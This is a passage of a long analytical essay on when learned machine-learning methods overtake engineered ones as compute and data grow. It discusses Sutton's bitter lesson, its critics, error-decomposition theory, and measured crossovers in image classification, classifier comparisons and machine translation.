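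Two years later the record error was 9.0 per cent, and their estimates for reaching 5 per cent had fallen to 10^26 operations on the power law and 10^30 on the exponential. (The first edition counts in gigaflops and the revision in flops, so the numbers look more different than they are.) The estimated cost on the power law had fallen a hundredfold, to about $1 billion. About 10^23 operations corresponded to an error of 11.5 per cent on the 2020 power law and 9.0 per cent on the 2022 one. On the 2020 curve, that improvement would have taken about 30 times the computation. Better methods probably account for part of the difference, but the data and the accounting also changed.

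*The Great AI Reckoning*, a 2021 magazine version of the authors' argument, has a chart that puts 5 per cent error in 2025 if past gains continued, and warns of the computation and emissions this would involve. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, reports a talk in which Gabriel Manso, one of the four authors, used the same kind of trend to put 5 per cent a year later, in 2026, and 3 per cent in 2029. He added that the real limit was the ability to build computers powerful enough to train the models.

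Recent papers still report errors of around 10 per cent. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) credits the model EVA-02 with more than 90 per cent accuracy. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a record of 89.3 per cent for linear probing, a test in which researchers freeze a trained network and fit only a simple classifier on top. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 per cent for a network trained on ImageNet alone. The last two tests compare designs under restrictions, so neither result shows the lowest error achievable today.

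Progress on the benchmark has therefore fallen well behind the time trend, as Thompson and colleagues warned it would. This doesn't prove that computation is the reason. Their power law lets the error rate keep falling towards zero, but if many of the test images have wrong or ambiguous labels, the lowest achievable error could be above 5 per cent, and no amount of computation would bring it down to that level. Researchers may also have less reason to chase the last few points. *ViT-5* calls ImageNet the most widely used benchmark for vision networks, but uses it to compare network designs.

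It is harder to tell whether reaching a given error rate from scratch now takes less computation. EVA-02 makes fewer errors than NoisyStudent did in 2020 and has about a third fewer parameters, at 304 million, so it probably needs less computation to classify an image. But it learned with the help of a teacher network, and a full account of its training would have to include that network too.

### How much of this supports crossing curves

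The survey covers only deep learning, so it shows a shallow curve for neural networks but no curve for engineered methods to compare it with. The supplement does describe the system that won the ImageNet competition in 2010, which fed hand-designed image features, including SIFT, to a learned classifier. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 28.2 per cent of images, compared with 16.4 per cent for the neural network that won in 2012. These results show that the leader changed, but they can't be used to estimate the slopes of the two curves without knowing how much computation each system used and how hand-designed features performed with different amounts of computation.

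An exponent of 9 corresponds to a slope of 0.11, about the same as that of the engineered method in the worked example earlier. Neural networks could have overtaken hand-designed vision systems by slope alone only if those systems had improved even more slowly than that. This is possible, but the survey gives no reason to believe it. Thompson and colleagues instead explain the overtaking by the expert's floor, which they show in a simulation but do not measure in a real system. In the revision they moved the simulation to the supplement and put a sketch in the main text, adapted from a graph that others attribute to the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Like Chung's figure, the sketch is not based on measurements.

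The revision cites one real comparison, a study of text classification by Cunha and colleagues. Methods without neural networks did better when data were scarce, and neural networks did better when data were plentiful. Using the older methods instead of neural networks lowered performance by 5 per cent and made the work more than 23 times faster. This fits the view that flexible models overtake engineered ones but need much more computation, though the older methods also learned from data and so were only partly engineered. Thompson and colleagues also report that, when they wrote, engineered knowledge was still ahead in recognizing known objects such as vehicles, for which designers can build in the relevant geometry and physics.

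Their evidence also complicates Sutton's account of where the computation comes from. For decades, neural networks grew about as fast as hardware improved, so the cost of running the largest ones stayed roughly stable. From 2012 to 2019, the computation in the largest systems grew about tenfold a year, far faster than chips improved, and much of the increase came from running more machines for longer. ResNeXt-101, an image classifier from 2017, trained on eight processors for a little over ten days. Two years later, NoisyStudent used about 1,000 specialized processors for six days. Falling prices alone can't explain a jump of that size. Researchers also had to be willing to spend more. According to Gill, Manso put training at only about 10 per cent of a model's total cost, with the rest spent on using it.

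At Chung's rate, where the same money buys ten times as much computation every five years, halving the error takes about 13 years with an exponent of 9 and 18 with the revised exponent of 12.1. If computation grew tenfold every year instead, it would take about three or four years, but someone would have to keep paying for that growth. Thompson and colleagues expect the expense to push researchers towards more efficient methods, including some that bring back expert knowledge of the kind Sutton expects growing computation to make unnecessary.

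## The view that better ideas, more than compute, made the difference

Brooks, a roboticist who answered Sutton within a week, thinks AI never stopped relying on human knowledge. In his view, people who think learning has replaced human insight overlook the insight that goes into network designs, training procedures and labels. If he is right, a learned method overtaking an engineered one may only mean that one human design has beaten another.

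### Structure inside the learned methods

Brooks's first example is the convolutional network. People designed its front end to handle objects appearing anywhere in the picture. He says making a network learn this too would be pedantic and increase the computation needed for training by "many orders of magnitude", though he gives no measurement.

Brooks also thinks that networks do badly where designers have left such knowledge out. Human vision corrects for the colour of the light, so people see a stop sign as red in most conditions. One network for self-driving cars read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks says no human would do this, because speed limit signs are white. More training images might fix the problem, but people would have to collect them and label them with whatever the network is supposed to learn. Brooks counts that as building in knowledge too,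 and he calls the claim that AI succeeds without people "sleight of hand".

This is an argument against assuming that the curves are fixed. In Chung's figure, all the curves exist from the start, and which one is highest changes as compute grows. In reality, nobody could use more compute to improve a convolutional network until someone had invented it.

Defenders of the crossing model can cite the Vision Transformer of 2020. The newsletter essay *the bitter lesson six years on* recounts that this model dropped convolution, let every patch of an image draw on every other patch, and took the lead once it had more than 300 million training images. So a network with enough data could do without the structure that Brooks thought it pedantic to leave out. But the Vision Transformer still applies the same weights to every patch, and people still had to invent it.

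Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues on more general philosophical grounds that machine learning can't yield any conclusions from data without conceptual or theoretical resources. The crossing model is compatible with this claim because structure in the model is a matter of degree.

It is also unclear how much insight contributes to good structure. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), choosing a network design for a given dataset is still largely trial and error, and researchers have found principled methods only for toy settings. Trials use computation, so cheaper computation also helps people find better designs. That makes it harder to divide the credit between ideas and compute than either Brooks or Sutton suggests.

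### Counting the whole cost

Brooks wants to compare methods by all the resources they use, including human ingenuity, money and electricity. He also doubts that computation will keep getting cheaper quickly. He writes that some computer architects say the doubling time for computation on a single chip is lengthening from one year to twenty. In the earlier example, a budget that doubled every year reached the crossing in 6.6 years, but one that doubled every twenty years would take 133 years.

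This is an objection to the claim that methods will move along the curves as time passes, not to the curves themselves. The obvious answer is that researchers can use more chips, as Thompson and colleagues found they had. Nielsen, a scientist and writer whose notes on Sutton's essay are otherwise fairly critical, guesses that computation per unit of cost could still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. A millionfold improvement over thirty years would mean doubling every 18 months. One of his reasons is that specialized chips could get better. Brooks counts these chips as hidden human work because engineers have to design them around a particular network structure.

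Brooks's point is stronger for the computation a system uses while it runs. He puts the computers in a self-driving car at about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain, and says that many small robots can't supply that much power. An engineered method can therefore remain the better choice on a small robot even after a learned one has overtaken it in a data centre.

### Training data in disguise

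Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also replied to Sutton in 2019. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) cites him when it describes built-in structure as "training data in disguise". More data can make up for a method's lack of strong assumptions, and some assumptions may be worth exponentially more data than others.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used almost the same phrase to argue the opposite. The blog post *Bias is the Absence of Data* quotes him as saying that most added methods are extra training data in disguise, so their benefit vanishes when data are plentiful.

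The benefit of structure vanishes as data grows if the structure is worth a fixed number of extra examples, but not if it multiplies the value of every example. Suppose that error falls as n^(−0.3), where n is the number of examples. Structure worth a million extra examples lowers error by 19 per cent when there are a million real examples, but by only 0.3 per cent when there are 100 million. Structure that makes every example count double lowers error by 19 per cent at any scale.

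The curves don't cross in either case. The method with less structure can move ahead only if the other method's extra structure also hurts it, most obviously by ruling out the right answer. A commenter on Brooks's post says the designer's problem is to find knowledge that "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions". Welling's idea therefore undermines the assumption that more structure always means an earlier plateau.

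Experiments with symmetry give this view some support. A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. For example, rotating a molecule also rotates the forces the network predicts. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) compares transformers with and without this property built in. The equivariant transformers needed less data, although training the others on transformed copies of the data could close that gap. The equivariant transformers also performed better at every training compute budget tested.

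The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), however, cites recent work suggesting that exact symmetry may hinder scaling. But it also cites findings that reverse the roles in Chung's figure. Training on rotated copies could give better accuracy when data were scarce, while a network that first turned parts of its input to a standard orientation improved faster as data grew. The tutorial concludes that blanket rules for or against built-in symmetry are unhelpful.

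Physics may be where built-in structure is hardest to replace. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says ordinary deep learning is almost hopeless on some problems in lattice field theory, which represents quantum fields on a grid, but works once the network enforces the right symmetries. Cranmer thinks learning without those symmetries built in takes much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. If so, the curve for the learned method with less structure rises more slowly with compute, the opposite of what Chung drew.

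Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, suggests that Sutton's lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. A defender of the lesson could accept this limit and still apply it to chess, Go, speech and vision, where experts know things they can't easily write down. The rules these experts write are incomplete, so systems built on them have an error floor. A symmetry that holds exactly doesn't cause this problem, because stating it omits nothing.

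### Deep Blue and other hybrids

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, is Sutton's first example of computation outperforming knowledge. Nielsen replies that Deep Blue used a great deal of both. It evaluated about 200 million positions a second on custom chips, using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess.

One of these features concerned rooks, which are more valuable on a file (a column of the board) that no pawn blocks. If a pawn blocked the file but could leave it by capturing an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the bonus it would get on an unblocked file. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, the program's designers call this feature critically important in the second game of the match. Many other features came from experts' analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost.

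Deep Blue is therefore a poor example of computation beating human knowledge, and it weakens the evidence that engineered methods plateau. Its designers kept adding chess knowledge as the hardware improved, and its search applied that knowledge to millions of positions a second. Sutton's defenders can reply that rival programs also had chess knowledge, so search set Deep Blue apart. Nielsen cites no test of Deep Blue with fewer features or slower chips, and without one we can't say how much knowledge and search each contributed.

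Nielsen agrees that the later success of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, supports Sutton's claim. He guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he says he has no evidence for this. The crossing model would also predict that loss, so Nielsen's objection counts more against Sutton's reading of 1997 than against the model.

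Garcia Satorras, Akata and Welling (2019), in *Combining Generative and Discriminative Models for Hybrid Inference*, measured what a hybrid can gain. They simulated an object moving with air resistance and varying acceleration, and tried to recover its path from noisy measurements of its position. They compared three methods:

- **Engineered:** a Kalman smoother, which combines the measurements with equations of motion. They gave it equations for constant velocity, which omit air resistance and acceleration.
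- **Learned:** a neural network that passes information between neighbouring points in time.
- **Hybrid:** the same simplified equations, with a neural network that corrects the estimate at each round of calculation.

The training paths ranged from 50 to 100,000 time steps. Averaged over seven runs, the hybrid beat both other methods at every amount of data, with a clear lead over the smoother beyond about 1,000 steps. A second test used the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of a chaotic system, with 50,000 steps of training data. On one example path, the mean squared error was 0.061 for the network, 0.037 for a smoother adapted to non-linear motion and 0.017 for the hybrid.

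The smoother in the first test resembles the expert in Thompson and colleagues' simulation, who unknowingly leaves out one variable. The hybrid fixes the omission by learning only what the equations miss, which is often simpler than learning the whole motion. An engineered method may therefore be able to avoid its floor and keep its equations, a possibility that a drawing with only two curves doesn't show.

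A defender would answer that the hybrid got past the equations' limits by learning, so its success is hardly a defeat for learning. The data were also simulated, and we can't tell much from results with up to 100,000 steps about how a plain network would compare given billions of steps. Sutton's objection to starting with knowledge is that it has turned out badly in practice, and a small simulation can't settle that.

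### "Ultimately" has no date

Sutton writes that general methods are "ultimately the most effective". Nielsen asks whether this means in five years, in twenty or in a hundred. Sutton's essay doesn't say when there will be enough computation. If an engineered method is still ahead, his supporters can always say that a general method will overtake it later, so it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute his claim.

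Nielsen also lists problems that nobody solves by learning, such as building operating systems and pocket calculators. In integer factorization, he says, human understanding has produced far more progress than faster hardware has. The simplest factoring method tries every possible divisor up to the number's square root, which takes up to about 10^(d/2) divisions for a d-digit number, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle numbers only six digits longer in the same time.

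One reply is that factorization isn't AI. Nielsen thinks this avoids the difficulty by definition, because it limits AI to the problems that hand-built methods handle badly. A better reply is to drop the word "ultimately" from Sutton's sentence and measure the curves. Two fitted curves predict a crossing point, and later measurements can show that the prediction was wrong. This makes the crossing model easier to refute than Sutton's sentence, but its forecasts hold only until someone improves one of the methods.

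### Scarce data and a changing world

Brooks observes that a person may need only a handful of examples to learn something, while a training set for the same task holds billions. The crossing model already allows engineered methods to lead when data are scarce. The objection adds the possibility that the crossing requires more data than anyone will ever have.

Rogers makes this argument for language. Developers will cover most of the common patterns however they sample text, because a few patterns account for much of what people write. Rare patterns form a long tail, and developers don't know which of them their model has missed. The world also keeps changing, so developers need new human contributions as well as more computation.

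Rogers thinks Sutton's essay has a loophole, because he objects to using researchers' knowledge but not to using knowledge that people put into the training data. Developers now choose data to improve results on particular benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the older AI practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now sample hundreds of examples for each pattern. Her argument extends Brooks's point about labels to language models, and it implies that the learned method's curve partly reflects human work.

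Sutton's side can reply that most people who wrote the text on the internet weren't trying to build a language model, and that nobody had to work out the rules of language first. This reply is weaker for data that developers commission or select for a task. The long tail of rare cases is also a problem for engineered systems, whose rules cover only the cases their designers thought of.

Changing conditions also make prediction difficult. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a method will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on, and a learning curve measured that way doesn't show what happens when conditions change. Garcia Satorras and colleagues faced a simple case of this, since moving a path to a place not seen in training could have made their network's estimates worse. They gave the network the differences between successive positions instead of the positions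 themselves, so it didn't have to learn that motion works the same way everywhere. Enough varied data might have taught the network the same thing, but collecting that data requires knowing in advance what will vary.

### What the three views predict

Not all proponents have taken a position on every point, so some of these entries are inferences from their arguments rather than positions they have stated.

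| Point to examine | Growing compute | Flexible models at a steep price | Better ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do rankings reverse as data grow? | Yes, if compute grows too | Yes, if the experts left something out | Only if the built-in structure is wrong or incomplete |
| Do engineered methods stop improving? | Yes, they plateau | Yes, at a floor set by what they omit | Not if people revise them or add a learned part |
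| Do learned methods have steeper slopes? | Yes | Not necessarily, since a lower floor is enough | It depends on how well the structure fits the task |
| What caused past crossovers? | Mainly cheaper computation | Flexibility, with much more computation and spending | Mainly new designs and human-made data |
| Can anyone date a crossover in advance? | Only as "in the long run" | Roughly, by extrapolating costs | No, because it depends on future inventions |

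## Why statistical theory expects curves to cross

The three views disagree about what caused past crossovers, but statistical theory gives a reason, independent of that history, to expect crossings. Statisticians split a model's error into parts, only some of which shrink as data grow. If two models have different amounts of each part, the one with more error on a small dataset can have less error on a large one.

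### The parts of a model's error

Fitting a model means choosing one prediction rule from a set of candidates. Suppose house prices rise with floor area along a curve, and someone predicts them with a straight line. Even the best straight line misses the bend, which causes approximation error. With only ten sales to learn from, the fitted line will also be some way from the best line, which adds estimation error. Ten thousand sales would remove almost all the estimation error but none of the approximation error.

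A larger set of candidates, such as all smooth curves, has a smaller approximation error but usually a larger estimation error, because more of the candidates will fit a small sample by luck. Statisticians measure both errors against the best possible predictor, so neither includes noise that no predictor could remove.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, add a third part, the optimization error, which remains when the search for the candidate that best fits the data stops early. They call a problem small-scale if the main limit is the amount of data, in which case a researcher can keep computing until the optimization error is negligible. If the main limit is computing time, they call the problem large-scale, and it can then be better to process many examples roughly than a few exactly.

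Bottou and Bousquet's main example compares two ways of fitting the same model. Ordinary gradient descent goes through all the data each time it adjusts the weights, while stochastic gradient descent adjusts them after every example. The stochastic method is poor at finding the exact best fit, but they find that it gives the lowest error on new data when time is limited. If estimation error falls only as 1/√n, their bounds imply that halving the error takes about four times the computation with ordinary gradient descent and twice with stochastic. The constant factors in these bounds can favour the ordinary method, especially when the error is much more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others. The two compute-performance curves can therefore cross even though both methods fit the same model.

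### A small, slightly wrong model against a flexible one

Let an expert choose a model with five parameters and a small mistake in its assumptions. Its error after n observations is

b + k/n

where b is the approximation error and k/n the estimation error. (The floor is now b, which the earlier formula called f.) The form k/n has good theoretical support. Viering and Loog report that for maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting probability models, the logarithmic loss approaches its floor as d/2n, where d is the number of parameters. For a wrong model, d becomes an effective number of parameters and the floor is the loss of the closest model in the set. For squared error in units of the noise variance, the estimation error is about d/n, so five parameters give k = 5. Let b = 0.02.

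The flexible model gains parameters as the data grow. Suppose that with d parameters it has an approximation error of 1/d and an estimation error of d/n. Their sum is smallest when d = √n, which makes each error 1/√n and the total 2/√n. This is a power law, A·n^(−r), with A = 2 and r = 1/2. Five general-purpose parameters would leave an approximation error of 0.2. The expert model's five parameters use the expert's knowledge to reduce that error to 0.02, which would otherwise take 50 general-purpose parameters.

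The curves cross where 0.02 + 5/n = 2/√n. Multiplying by n and writing x for √n gives 0.02x² − 2x + 5 = 0, so x is about 97.4 and n about 9,500. The other solution is near n = 7, which is too few observations for either formula to mean much. If the expert halves b to 0.01, the crossing moves to about 39,000 observations.

| Observations | Expert's model, b = 0.02 | Expert's model, b = 0.01 | Flexible model |
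|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.063 |
| 9,500 | 0.0205 | 0.0105 | 0.0205 |
| 39,000 | 0.0201 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |

By the time the curves cross, the expert's estimation error is only about 0.0005. Ignoring it leaves b = A·n^(−r), which gives the approximation

n* ≈ (A/b)^(1/r)

or 10,000 observations for b = 0.02 and 40,000 for b = 0.01. How fast the expert's model learns hardly matters. Doubling k moves the crossing only from 9,500 to about 9,000, while doubling A moves it to 39,500. Halving b multiplies the crossing by roughly 2^(1/r), which is four here. With the slope of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured for image classification, it would be about nine. With their 0.066 for language modelling, it would be about 36,000.

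The expert's model also has the steeper slope: its error above the floor falls as 1/n, a slope of 1, compared with 1/2 for the flexible model. Without the floor, the expert's error would be 5/n, and the flexible model would never catch up. As in Thompson and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 candidate variables, the curves therefore cross because the expert's model has an error floor, not because the flexible model learns faster.

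The expert's curve flattens because its model has almost finished learning, but on a plot of the raw errors this can make the flexible model look like the faster learner. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the expert's curve at n observations is k/(bn + k), which is 0.71 at 100 observations, 0.5 at 250, 0.2 at 1,000 and 0.03 at the crossing. The flexible model's line is steeper from 250 observations onward, so someone who fitted straight lines to the later points would wrongly conclude that it learns faster. Richman's insurance figures can be read in the same two ways.

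For the curves to cross, the expert's knowledge must also be useful but incomplete. If b = 0, the flexible model never overtakes the expert's. If b is above 0.2, the equation has no solution and the flexible model is ahead at every sample size. Five general-purpose parameters would leave b at 0.2, so an expert who knows nothing useful never leads.

As in Thompson and colleagues' simulation, the crossing comes later if we plot the same two models against computation, counted as the number of parameters times the number of observations. For a budget of C steps, the flexible model does best with (C/2)^(1/3) parameters, which gives an error of about 1.89·C^(−1/3). The curves cross near 840,000 steps, where the flexible model uses about 11,200 observations and has 75 parameters, compared with 97 at the crossing on the data axis. When computation is limited, it is therefore better to use a smaller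 model and process more data. The expert's model needs fewer than 50,000 steps to process 9,500 observations, so it leads over a much wider range on the computation axis. Halving b multiplies the computation needed to reach the crossing by eight, whereas it multiplies the data needed by four on the data axis.

### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) gave a theoretical argument for crossings between two widely used classifiers and looked for them in real data. Both classifiers are learned methods, rather than one engineered and one learned, but one has much more structure than the other.

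Naive Bayes is a generative classifier. It models what examples of each class look like, then picks the class more likely to have produced a new example. It assumes that features are independent within a class. In a spam filter, this would mean that spam containing "bank" is no more likely than other spam to contain "account". Logistic regression is a discriminative classifier, which fits its weights directly to telling the classes apart and doesn't need that assumption. In the pairings Ng and Jordan study, both methods compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and they have the same number of weights. The extra structure in naive Bayes is the independence assumption, which it uses to set those weights.

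With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it converges to the best linear classifier and naive Bayes converges to some linear classifier. Ng and Jordan also show that logistic regression needs a number of examples at most proportional to the number of features to come close to the error it would reach with unlimited data. Under certain conditions, naive Bayes comes close to its own unlimited-data error with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

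The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates how often each feature occurs in each class separately, by counting. The chance that any one estimate is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a small increase in examples is enough to handle many more features. By the standard bound, about 450 examples of each class are enough to bring all the estimates for 100 yes-or-no features within 0.1 of their true values with 95 per cent probability, and about 680 are enough for 10,000 features. Accurate estimates give accurate predictions only if few examples fall close to the threshold between the classes. Ng and Jordan show that few do if a fixed share of the features carry information about the class and the features don't depend on each other too strongly.

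Naive Bayes may therefore approach its higher error floor while logistic regression is still far from its lower one. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. They found the predictions held up surprisingly well and attributed the exceptions, where logistic regression never caught up, mostly to a shortage of data.

Xue and Titterington (2008) were less convinced. In *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, they repeated the experiments and found the reversal in all eight datasets with continuous features but only three of the seven with discrete ones. The other four had at most 277 usable records, and one of them had 24, so a shortage of data could plausibly explain why no reversal appeared.

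Xue and Titterington's simulations are more informative because they controlled how wrong the generative model was. When the data satisfied its assumptions, the appropriate generative model stayed ahead at every training size they tried, up to 200 examples. When the data badly violated the assumptions, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing sign that the generative models approached their floors faster. They conclude that the reversal may not be reliable. Their results still fit the worked example, in which the curves don't cross if b is zero or too large.

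Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theorem to more than two classes. They also dropped the unrealistic assumption that logistic regression can directly minimize its number of training mistakes, and analysed the smoother loss used in practice. They then fitted both classifiers to image features from large pre-trained networks. Naive Bayes approached its own error floor faster in every setting, but they report the reversal only for networks trained on labelled images.

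### When engineers revise the model

Engineers can lower b by revising their model. Xue and Titterington tested one such revision on datasets with continuous features, dropping the generative model's independence assumption. The revised model did worse than the original with little data and better with plenty. Logistic regression eventually overtook the original on all eight of these datasets. It overtook the revised model on only six, and with large training sets the two performed about equally well.

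If the available data double every year, the flexible model's error in the worked example falls by 29 per cent a year. Once that model has nearly caught up, the engineers keep their lead only if they cut b at least as fast. If the flexible model's slope were 0.1, they would need to cut b by only 7 per cent a year. A shallow slope for the learned method therefore delays the crossing and makes it easier for engineers to postpone it further.

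The theory doesn't predict how fast people reduce b. Bottou and Bousquet hold the set of candidates fixed and deliberately leave out the choice of models and features, which they don't think can be treated meaningfully in general. But much of the dispute between Sutton and Brooks is about that choice.

Handwritten rules that are not fitted to data have no estimation error, so their learning curve is flat, and with b = 0.02 the flexible model would cross it at 10,000 observations. Their performance can still vary with things other than the amount of data. For example, a chess program with a handwritten evaluation can choose better moves when it searches further ahead. None of the three parts of the error accounts for this computation, which happens when the program is used.

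### Curves that don't fall smoothly

In both formulas in the worked example, the error falls steadily. But *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases in which more data make a model worse, even on average over many samples. In one pattern, called peaking or double descent, the error rises and then falls again. Researchers observed it in 1989 in a linear classifier, whose error often peaks when the number of examples is about equal to the number of features. At that point the fit is very unstable, and small errors in the estimates have large effects. Deep neural networks can show the same pattern. A flexible model with such a peak could overtake an engineered one, fall behind and overtake it again.

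The number of parameters in a neural network is a poor guide to how much data it needs. The classical trade-off also suggests that a model with far more parameters than examples should have a huge estimation error, yet NoisyStudent, which held the ImageNet record in 2020, had about 400 parameters for every labelled image.

The error of a small, wrong model can also fall at first, then rise and never recover, however much data the model gets. Loog and Viering call this pattern dipping. It can happen when training minimizes something other than the error that people care about. That mismatch is common, since most classifiers minimize a smooth loss while their users count mistakes. An engineered model that dips ends up with a higher error than the best candidate in its set, so a learned method could pass it earlier than we would expect from b.

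In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for Ng and Jordan's reversal in transformers. They trained networks with one, six and twelve layers from scratch to classify text, using nine datasets and training sets of at least 128 examples. The discriminative networks learned only to predict the label, while the generative ones also learned to model the text.

In these experiments, the size of the network affected both whether the ranking reversed and which method won on large samples. With one layer, all the networks performed close to chance when data were scarce, and only the discriminative one kept improving as data grew, so the ranking never reversed. With six layers, a generative network that learned to restore masked-out text led on small samples, and the discriminative one overtook it as data grew. With twelve layers, generative networks again led on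 small samples, but the best network on large samples had learned to fill in missing words, a method Kasa and colleagues class as "pseudo-generative". They suggest that learning to fill in words worked like pre-training and led the network to solutions that generalize better.

### Rates without constants

Most theoretical results are upper bounds on error. Viering and Loog point out that the standard bounds apply to the worst possible data, which can differ at each sample size, whereas a learning curve describes one fixed problem. The real error can fall much faster than the bound, so two bounds may cross where the learning curves do not.

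Bounds also usually leave out constants. Suppose the number of training examples naive Bayes needed was 100 times the natural logarithm of the number of features, and logistic regression needed one example per feature. Logistic regression would then approach its lowest error with fewer examples in any problem with fewer than about 650 features. Bottou and Bousquet call the constants in their own results "very important in practice".

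Very flexible methods may have no guaranteed rate of improvement. Viering and Loog describe a result by Bousquet and colleagues for problems in which some candidate makes no mistakes. For these problems, the best possible learner's error falls exponentially, as a power law or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the set of candidates, and for some of the most general sets it falls arbitrarily slowly. A method whose error tends to zero will eventually pass any engineered method with b above zero, so Sutton's "ultimately" can be correct even when no theorem limits how long that takes.

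Researchers who want to locate a crossing must therefore measure A, r and b accurately. In the worked example, a slope of 0.45 instead of 0.5 moves the crossing from 9,500 observations to about 27,000.

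## Whether rankings reverse as training data grows

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) measured a crossing of the kind that statistical theory predicts. They trained two types of system to translate English into Spanish. They started with 1/1024 of a collection of 385.7 million English words and their Spanish translations, and doubled the amount until they had used all of it.

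The older type, the phrase-based system, matches the words in each pair of sentences and counts how often short sequences of words translate each other. It translates a new sentence by combining entries from the resulting table. A language model scores how natural each run of Spanish words is, which helps the system choose among candidate translations. People chose these components and how they fit together. The newer type is a single neural network that takes in the English sentence, produces the Spanish one and learns all the steps in between from examples.

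Koehn and Knowles scored both with BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also appear in a human translation and penalizes output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100 and higher is better, so one method overtakes the other when its score rises above the other's.

| Training data (English words) | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
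| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

Koehn and Knowles put the crossing at about 15 million words of training data. With the least data, the neural system translated a sentence about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent but unrelated Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. Its translations became respectable at around 6 million words.

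They describe the neural system's learning curve as much steeper, but how much steeper depends on the amount of data. Over the six doublings from the smallest sample to 24.1 million words, the neural system gained about 4.0 BLEU points per doubling and the phrase-based system about 1.4. Over the last four doublings, the neural system gained 1.35 points per doubling and the phrase-based system 0.93. So the neural system improved almost three times as fast while it was catching up, but only about one and a half times as fast afterwards. Most of the difference in slope comes from the smaller samples, where the neural system started from near-useless output. Projecting only the later rates backwards would have placed the crossing near 5 million words, a third of the real figure.

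Phrase-based translation is also a statistical method, which learns its phrase table and language model from data. The crossing is therefore between a learned method with more structure and one with less. Koehn and Knowles didn't test an engineered method, such as a system of handwritten grammar rules and dictionaries.

A phrase-based system with a much larger language model, trained on 2 billion words of Spanish, scored 30.4 with all the translated text, 2.0 points more than the ordinary version. At 0.93 points per doubling of translated text, the ordinary version would need more than four times as much to match that gain. The neural system still scored higher with all the data, but it must have needed more data to overtake this system than to overtake the ordinary one.

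### How tuning moved the crossing

Koehn and Knowles mostly used the neural software's default settings, which suit large collections of text. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that these settings were why the neural system did so badly with little data. They took the earlier results to show that the neural system needs more than 100 million words to outperform the phrase-based system, presumably because they had in mind the version with the large language model.

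To test their explanation, they translated German TED talks into English, starting with 3.2 million words of training text and halving it five times, to 100,000. Their baseline neural system mostly followed the settings of Koehn and Knowles. They then added general techniques that the baseline lacked, and tuned the resulting system for the smallest sample. The table gives the BLEU scores, averaged over three training runs.

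| System | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.87 | 26.60 |
| Neural, baseline | 0.00 | 25.70 |
| Neural, with general techniques | 7.20 | 31.93 |
| Neural, also tuned for 100,000 words | 16.57 | 32.80 |

The baseline neural system was behind at every size, so its crossing lay above 3.2 million words. With the general techniques, the neural system was ahead at 3.2 million words but far behind at 100,000, so the crossing lay between the two. After tuning, it was ahead at every size, which put the crossing below 100,000 words. The crossing had moved by a factor of more than 32 with the same training text.

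Two of the changes for small data produced most of the improvement. The network builds words out of pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and Sennrich and Zhang cut that vocabulary from about 14,000 pieces to 2,000 so that each piece occurred often enough for the network to learn it. This added 4.9 points. Randomly hiding words and parts of the network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorize the examples, added about 3.5 more.

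Tuning also changed the slopes. The phrase-based system gained 2.1 points per doubling of the training data. The neural system gained 5.1 in its baseline form and 3.2 after all the improvements, which removed nearly two-thirds of its advantage in slope. Those improvements added more than 16 points at 100,000 words but only 7 at 3.2 million. A badly tuned learned method can therefore start lower and rise more steeply than a well-tuned one, which exaggerates both features of the curve that Chung drew.

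The tuned neural system still gained more per doubling than the phrase-based one. If each curve kept its slope below 100,000 words, the two would cross near 65,000 words. This estimate is very rough, because the neural system led by only 0.70 points at 100,000 words, and each system's scores varied by 0.2 or 0.3 points between runs.

Some details of the experiment favoured the neural system. Sennrich and Zhang searched for better settings only for that system, although they fitted the phrase-based system's internal weights in the usual way. They also derived the word pieces from the full training text, even for the smallest sample. Both systems used a separate set of 7,584 translated sentences for tuning, more than the 5,000 in the smallest training sample. Someone who had only 5,000 translated sentences would have to take the tuning data out of them, and might see a different ranking.

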